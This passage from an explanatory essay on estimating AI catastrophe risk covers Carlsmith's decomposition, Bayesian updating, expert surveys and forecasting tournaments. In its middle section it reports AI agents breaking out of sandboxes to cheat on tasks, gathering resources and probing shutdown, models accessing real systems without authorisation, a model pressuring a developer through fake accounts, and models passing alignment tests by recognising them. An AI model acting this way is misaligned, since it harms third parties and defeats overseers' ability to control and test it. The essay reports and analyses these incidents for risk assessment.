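Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind.

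In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to over 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Earlier arrival of the technology can't explain the whole increase, because the total would be only 7.9% if premise 1 were certain, and 9.9% if premise 2 were certain as well. Carlsmith must therefore have become more worried about the later premises or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover. Raising the two 40% estimates to 60%, for example, takes each premise from somewhat unlikely to somewhat likely and more than doubles the total, to about 12% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95).

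Someone who now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should put premise 1 close to 100%, but by the same arithmetic, that change alone raises Carlsmith's original estimate only from 5% to 8%. An earlier date brings the danger much closer without making catastrophe much more likely. Most of the disagreement about the total comes from premises 3 to 5.

### Whether the method lowers the answer

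Many people hesitate to assign any claim a probability above about 90%. Multiplying six steps at 90% gives 53%, and if a forecaster splits each step in two and gives every half 90%, the total falls to 28% although nothing about the world has changed. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter pointed out that its estimate implied about 94% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070. The commenter thought this was far too confident and asked what the world would have to look like for the method to give a high probability.

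Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true. As a check, the report includes a version with only three premises, to which Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, though Carlsmith, already used to thinking in six steps, admits that this is a weak test. Another commenter defended decomposition as a common tool of good forecasters. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance that a dramatic event will follow from an alarming one, and estimating each step separately corrects for this. The longest chain that commenter remembered using had four steps.

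Correlation between the steps can cause a larger error. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three steps towards catastrophe independently has an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. The first step then has a 50% chance. A forecaster who also gives 50% to the other two gets a total of 12.5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second has a 68% chance. If that happens too, the third has a 76% chance. The correct total is 26%, more than twice as high. Carlsmith warns about this mistake, which is easy to make because it takes effort to imagine being in a world where the earlier steps have already happened.

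The six premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe. A laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats the estimate as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, but doubts that the missing routes make up more than half of that risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%. The estimate also excludes misuse and the gradual loss of influence described earlier, in which every system does what its owner asks. Those risks need separate estimates.

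Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report before co-writing *AI 2027*, thought it made the risk look smaller by listing what must go wrong instead of what must go right. If safety requires the leading developer to align its systems, its rivals to do the same, and nobody to build a dangerous system later, and each has an 80% chance, then the chance of failure is 49%. Carlsmith also tried the positive wording and got the same answer, a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A forecaster who gets a 5% risk with one wording and 49% with the other has contradicted themselves, and will probably learn more from finding the source of the contradiction than from averaging the two numbers.

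### How well supported the premises are

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their probabilities and published a dozen of the reviews. The overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). The higher figure is nearly four million times the lower one. Much of that gap comes from multiplying the premises' probabilities together. Assigning about 8% to every premise gives 0.00002%, while assigning 96% to each gives about 77%.

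Thorstad mainly objects that the premises lack support. It is easy to show that power would be useful to a system with almost any goal, but much harder to show that real systems will pursue power so far that they disempower all of humanity. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith offers too little argument for that step. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calls the report clear and well reasoned and agrees that the risk is at least 5%, but thinks 5% is much too low.

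Thorstad is right that the report relies heavily on judgement. Carlsmith describes the numbers as subjective and unstable, and acknowledges that most of the people consulted were friends and colleagues already worried about AI. But a weak argument for a premise isn't evidence against it, so a forecaster who finds the argument weak should keep the probability they held before reading it. Reviewers disagree about what that starting probability should be. It should be close to zero if disempowerment by machines is one of countless strange things that might happen to humanity, but not if it is a natural result of building something more capable than people. Carlsmith adds that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need for one, because any policy on AI in effect relies on an estimate.

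*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Part of the gap between this view and Carlsmith's 5% exists because MIRI's claim assumes that superintelligence is built. Making Carlsmith's first two premises certain raises his total to 9.9%, and the rest of the gap is disagreement about whether developers can control what they build. MIRI's case also depends on four claims all being true: AI won't stop at human ability, superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will be wrong, and wrong goals would be lethal. If each claim is given a 95% chance, the chance that all four are true is 81%, so MIRI needs to be very sure of every one.

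*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes gaps in the evidence easier to see by splitting Carlsmith's third premise into two claims, one about misaligned goals and one about seeking power to achieve them. At the time, there were examples of AI systems with goals their developers hadn't intended, but no public example of a system seeking power to achieve such goals. By 2026, AI companies had much more evidence to report.

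### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their tasks, as described earlier. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents had first got loose inside the company and reached the internet in May. Over the summer, successive groups of agents coordinated to cheat, obtained resources and investigated what would happen when they were shut down. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at the end of July, and an investigation that METR published in August made it look considerably worse than the first announcements had.

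Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. It found the fourth in August among transcripts that the first scan had missed, then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

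Another incident happened during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a real software developer, who was not part of the test, to approve harmful code.

These incidents did nowhere near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. They bear mainly on the third, because they suggest that developers can train and test a system extensively and still be surprised by what it does. The rates are hard to interpret. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, but most of those transcripts may never have given the model a real system to break into. Dividing four by 481 million would give a rate that is even harder to interpret, because that search deliberately included huge numbers of transcripts in which nothing of the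 kind could have happened.

### Updating on an incident

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, a forecaster might see a 10% chance that AI systems built by current methods will eventually seize control unless developers change course, which is odds of 1 to 9. An incident that is three times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

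Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, in 100 of which the danger is real. An incident like this happens in 60 of those 100 worlds (60%) and in 180 of the other 900 (20%). The danger is real in 60 of the 240 worlds with an incident, so an incident should raise the forecast from 10% to 25%. It is real in 40 of the 760 worlds without one, so a summer without an incident should have lowered the forecast to about 5%. An incident should raise a forecaster's estimate only if its absence would have lowered it.

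People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about the ratio. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the configuration mistake explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later retreated from that statement, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. There is a case for the letter's explanation, since a well-meaning model might break into a computer if developers asked it to and told it that the computer was simulated. But a critic could reply that a safe model should notice signs that the target is real, and stop.

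| Reading of the incident | Likelihood ratio | A 10% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Any capable system in that position would have done the same | 1 | 10% |
| A safe system would usually have noticed and stopped | 3 | 25% |
| A safe system would almost never behave like this | 10 | 53% |

The ratios are only illustrative, but they show how three careful people can read the same transcript and arrive at forecasts of 10%, 25% and 53%. Forecasts also depend on where people start. With a ratio of 3, a sceptic at 1% moves to 3% and a worried forecaster at 50% moves to 75%. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 49 to 72 percentage points.

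Few people put numbers on this process. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of it. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, argued in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. By October 2026, after learning disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident, Gowers had abandoned a half-written essay on the subject and started again. In the new essay, Gowers urges people to take extinction seriously but is still too uncertain to defend any particular position on the risk.

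Counting related incidents as independent evidence is a common mistake. Anthropic's four cases shared a developer, a testing partner and a configuration mistake, so the last three were much less surprising after the first, and the four together may deserve little more weight than one. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3, treating them as independent would give a combined ratio of 81 and raise a 10% forecast to 90%. Similar behaviour in systems that different companies had trained separately would be stronger evidence. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), which he gave to a subcommittee in September as METR's president, addressed such patterns across the industry.

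Incidents can also lower the risk, because people react to them. If the incidents triple the odds of Carlsmith's third premise, its probability rises from 40% to 67% and the total rises from 5.1% to 8.6%. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after the incidents both companies reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If such responses cut the fourth premise from 65% to 45%, the total falls back to about 6%. Carlsmith expected a good number of these warning shots before any really destructive failure, even in futures that turn out well. How companies and governments respond may therefore be more informative than the incidents themselves.

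### When good behaviour is weak evidence

Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute agree that they improved but disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could models recognising that they are being tested. METR (2026) had warned in a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that such awareness might weaken the results of alignment tests.

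Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 20% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass lowers the forecast from 10% to about 2%. If a dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the forecast only to about 9%. The test and its result are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell how reassuring a pass is without knowing whether the model recognised the test.

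Forecasters may learn little about rare situations from an AI system's good behaviour, even when that behaviour is real. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gives about a 90% chance that today's systems reasonably balance what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs and, if they do, about an 80% chance that this stays true up to the first superintelligences. That makes a 72% chance that both hold. Even then, he thinks misaligned AI would pose more than a 10% existential risk, because of what the systems might do on the remaining inputs. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt thought more of the risk came from systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals. Millions of helpful conversations hardly change the forecast if RohanS is right, but they should be more reassuring if Cotton-Barratt is, provided that the systems aren't hiding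 their goals.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. These views are consistent because Carlsmith's third premise concerns systems that can plan to gain power and understand what it would bring them, and a weaker system's good behavior may not carry over to such systems.

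### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from the company's own models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Like Carlsmith, the *Risk Report* breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, but it looks for steps where that path would fail. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe, general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. If a model did have severe, general misalignment that went undetected, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its case for low risk therefore depends heavily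 on the first two claims.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the models' alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples missing from the public version.

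The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says that its conclusions didn't change during the company's checks. Agreement from a reviewer this critical is stronger evidence than agreement from a friendly one. But readers who see only the word "low" will miss that the reviewers doubted much of the company's reasoning even though they agreed with its conclusion.

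Their reason for agreeing also limits how long the verdict holds. If a model is incapable of taking over, no takeover will happen whether its aims are good or bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and years without a catastrophe provide no evidence about its aims. Once models are capable enough to take over, the verdict no longer applies, and forecasters have to rely on the evidence about alignment that METR found inadequate. A government could reasonably use the October review to judge the models it covers, but not to predict the risk from models a year later.

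In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk was low, partly because of limited capabilities. In November 2026, METR examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research had saturated, so the tests that might have settled the question were no longer useful.

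Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the published alignment tests. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. For the incidents of 2026, the most useful evidence would come from repeating them safely with models from several companies, varying how clear it is that the target is real. If models stopped as soon as the signs were clear, Anthropic's original explanation would be much more plausible. If they recognised that the target was real and carried on, a likelihood ratio near 1 would be very hard to defend.

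## Surveying experts, forecasters and the public

Splitting a risk into steps still requires someone to guess the probability of each step. A survey collects guesses from hundreds of people, which limits the influence of one eccentric respondent but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Typical estimates of the probability of the worst outcomes from AI range from 2% to about 50%, and much of that range comes from differences in who was asked and exactly what they were asked.

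| Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| Experts in a Delphi study, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI by late 2030, with no new safeguards | Mean about 17% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety, February 2026 | Existential risk by 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI directly kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
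| Audience at a Harvard event | Almost the same as in the first row | Median between 40% and 60% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Same as in the first row | Median 10% |

### Researchers who publish on AI

The 5% median is probably the figure people quote most often. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of the 2,778 who replied, only 1,321 answered this version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. A reader comparing two surveys should therefore check that both figures are medians.

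Only 15% of those invited took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the median would be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This is the most convincing check, because these respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI.

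Sceptics may have chosen not to respond, however. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that people with similar opinions might make up 10% of those who didn't reply, or 8.5% of all the researchers invited. If they would all have answered 0%, and everyone else who didn't reply would have answered like those who did, the median for the whole group would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. AI Impacts reports that this answer is also 5%.

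The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, partly because so many of them choose that round number. Adding or removing a few hundred respondents doesn't shift the median, but a real change of opinion might not either. Their forecasts of dates, which they can adjust by a single year, changed much more. Grace and colleagues found that the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

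AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle summarises their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By then the answers were about two years old and predated both the break-outs of summer 2026 and METR's evidence that research had sped up. In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That result can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% might want to slow down because the stakes are so high, while one who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown that rivals would ignore.

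### The expert panel's forecasts of disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the most informative of these surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. FRI collects written reasons as well as numerical forecasts, and it can survey the same people again to see whether they have changed their minds.

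In May and June 2026, FRI asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, first if progress up to 2030 was slow and then if it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
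|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are low for a world in which machines can do anything the best humans can. Subtracting each row from the next, which is only roughly valid for medians, gives a risk of four percentage points over the two decades after 2030, or 0.2 points a year, and about 0.1 points a year over the following half-century. The median expert seems to expect that people will usually manage such systems, and that the danger will fall as people gain experience. But the question covers only mass death, so the figures exclude any takeover that keeps people alive.

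Panellists who were optimistic about AI and those who were pessimistic agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. To compare AI with other threats, FRI divided each person's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of one from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

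The panel thinks a smaller disaster is much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters give a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031, which implies overall chances of roughly 31% and 15% for the median expert. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Many of these disasters would not involve misaligned AI, so a government that waited for one as its warning about misalignment might learn the wrong lesson.

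### The panel's dates for AGI

A month earlier, FRI had asked the panel about artificial general intelligence. FRI defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a headline date of 2050 for AGI, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and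 a median year of 2047.

These dates are decades later than the 2027 estimates described earlier, partly because the definition covers every office job and not only AI research. But the panel's shorter-range forecasts suggest that the panel may also have been too cautious about the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. If Naam's conversion from other benchmarks is right, a model had passed eight hours by September 2026. A software benchmark may reveal little about the rest of the economy, but if the experts were four years out on the benchmark, their AGI dates may well be too late.

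FRI also asked its panellists in summer 2025, and again nine months later in spring 2026, to predict how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

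Behind these averages, individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised theirs by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The forecasts were about the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad, so the shift doesn't show that the panel had become more afraid of catastrophe. In the spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. All these answers came before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents.

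### Who is asked, and what they have read

The 59 safety leaders in the opening table attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on preventing such catastrophes. Their median of 25% is five times that of the researchers in 2023. Selection must explain part of the gap, because people who think AI is safe are unlikely to make a career of preventing AI disasters. But the leaders have also spent far longer on the arguments than most computer scientists, and it would be odd to trust them less for having studied the question.

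Many AI experts barely know those arguments. In one survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind the earlier off-switch calculation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that people who hear the arguments are persuaded by them, or that people who are already worried seek them out. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the arguments to a random half of a group, giving the other half equally good counterarguments, and asking everyone for their probability of catastrophe some weeks later.

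Who chooses to take part can greatly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question researchers answered in 2023 for an audience at Harvard University. Before anyone had heard the speakers, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap between these answers and the researchers' partly to the audience having chosen to come. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered bands instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered.

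AI researchers are a self-selected group too. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since less optimistic people would have chosen other work. That would tend to make their predicted dates too early, and it could push their risk estimates in either direction. AI Impacts found smaller biases among those who replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also somewhat less likely to take part, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their underrepresentation would slightly raise the survey's estimates of that risk.

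### Prompts and answer formats

Asking people about extinction prompts them to think about it. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London (UCL) instead asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that, on the whole, existential threats were not the researchers' main worry.

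This result is compatible with a median of 5%. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The UCL question shows what is on researchers' minds, but a government weighing up a rare disaster needs to know how likely they think it is. An unprompted question is still a useful check, because people may have hardly considered a probability they give only when asked. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the researchers the UCL team invited took part, so nonresponse is a bigger problem for the UCL survey than for its own.

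The answer options also affect the results. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave catastrophic harm from misalignment about 17% under existing practices and 9% with cost-effective safeguards. People tend to spread probability across whatever categories they see, and an expert with no idea might put 20% on each level. Some risks scored far lower than others, so the experts weren't simply spreading their answers evenly. But if the form had offered two levels above a million deaths instead of one, the total for catastrophic harm would probably have been higher.

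Each expert in that study also rated only risks within their own expertise, so the misalignment figure comes from people who know the subject and may have chosen it because it worried them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists experts from banks and other large companies, government safety institutes, universities and national governments. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of risks, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity, which suggests that even specialists' concerns differ from their estimates of harm.

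Polls of the public mostly describe likelihood in words instead of numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet the median member of the public on FRI's panel gave only a 35% chance to a much smaller AI disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Some of the poll's respondents may expect extinction after 2050, but it is more likely that many people call something "somewhat likely" when they think its chance is well below half. The 53% figure therefore does not show that most Americans expect extinction.

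Polls are better evidence of what voters would support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), published by the Associated Press in October 2026, reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

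*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of US national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, compared respondents' estimates of the risk with the level of risk they would accept. For 61%, the estimated chance of a catastrophe caused by AI had already reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. This comparison is more useful to a minister than either number alone, because one official may accept a 5% risk that another finds unacceptable. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, expects they would have changed the answers.

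### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

Two panels can both give an average 10% chance of catastrophe even if every member of the first says 10%, while half the members of the second say 0% and half say 20%. The first panel's members agree, but each is unsure what will happen. On the second panel, half the members are certain there will be no catastrophe, and some of the panel's members must be wrong about the probability. More debate might help the second panel find out why its members disagree, but the first has no disagreement to debate and needs new evidence.

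A survey's average can be separated into these two parts. Pick a respondent at random, and imagine that catastrophe then happens with the probability p which that person gave. If the average of all the answers is m, the variance of the outcome is

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right measures how unsure individuals are, and the second measures how much they disagree. For the 1,321 researchers, m is 0.162 and the standard deviation of their answers is 0.23, so the equation becomes 0.136 = 0.083 + 0.053. About 61% of the total comes from individuals' own uncertainty and 39% from disagreement between them, so the familiar picture of two camps, each certain of its position, is only partly right.

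Other answers from the same survey support this. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones.

The margin of error reported with survey results is different from both kinds of spread. The Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how much the average might have differed if the researchers had recruited other experts of the same sort. With 10,000 experts it would be very narrow, even if they disagreed widely and were all wrong.

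### Asking the language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offers. The median answer at default settings was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. By the calculation above, disagreement accounts for only about 2% of the models' total variance. In 88% of answers the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, ahead of competitive pressure, accidents within organisations and misuse.

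An official who asks a chatbot this question will therefore probably get an answer near 10%, whichever company made it. The models' answers are not independent, though the official could easily mistake them for agreement among 241 separate sources. The models learned from much the same text, which probably included the surveys in this section, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train models to answer sensitive questions in a measured way, and an answer of 10% fits that training.

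Respondents who share sources tend to make the same errors, which makes a large sample much less informative. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, the average of n respondents is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 241 models, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the sample to the equivalent of about two independent respondents, and even 0.1 would reduce it to fewer than ten. Nobody has measured the true correlation. The same formula applies to people who have read the same few essays, so the 59 safety leaders may also amount to far fewer than 59 independent opinions.

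Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain if the models are only repeating published polls. First, the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% for those costing $16. Expensive models are usually more capable, so they may have a better grasp of what AI can do, or they may have learned more from the writing of people who worry about AI. Second, longer reasoning left the best guess almost unchanged but raised the upper end of the plausible range. Estimates from newer models are also closer together than those from older ones, which Kauk thinks could come from shared training data or similar alignment methods. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without the published ones. Until someone runs that test, the models' 10% estimate adds almost no evidence to the human surveys it probably came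 from.

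## Running tournaments and combining forecasts

Most survey respondents answer alone, in a few minutes, and lose nothing if their answer is careless. A forecasting tournament pays people to be accurate and makes them defend their numbers to others who disagree. The largest such tournament on AI catastrophe took place in 2022. Two well-qualified groups gave careful estimates, but their estimates ended up far apart, so anyone who wants a single number still has to decide how to combine them.

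### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar dangers. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000.

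Participants first made their forecasts alone. In the second stage, superforecasters and experts joined separate teams and revised their forecasts. FRI then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised its own once more.

Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts about the next few years, and for comments and explanations that their teammates voted the most useful. FRI couldn't wait to check forecasts for dates after 2030, so it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring.

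Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians for the superforecasters and for the 30 or so AI experts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
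| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%.

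The groups were much closer on what to do. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did this even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one. They may have thought that AI risk was getting too little money for its size.

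### Why few people changed their minds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger reports that the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 started at 0.5% and ended at 0.38%, while the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median only fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger puts little weight even on this convergence, because news about AI safety during those months could have caused it.

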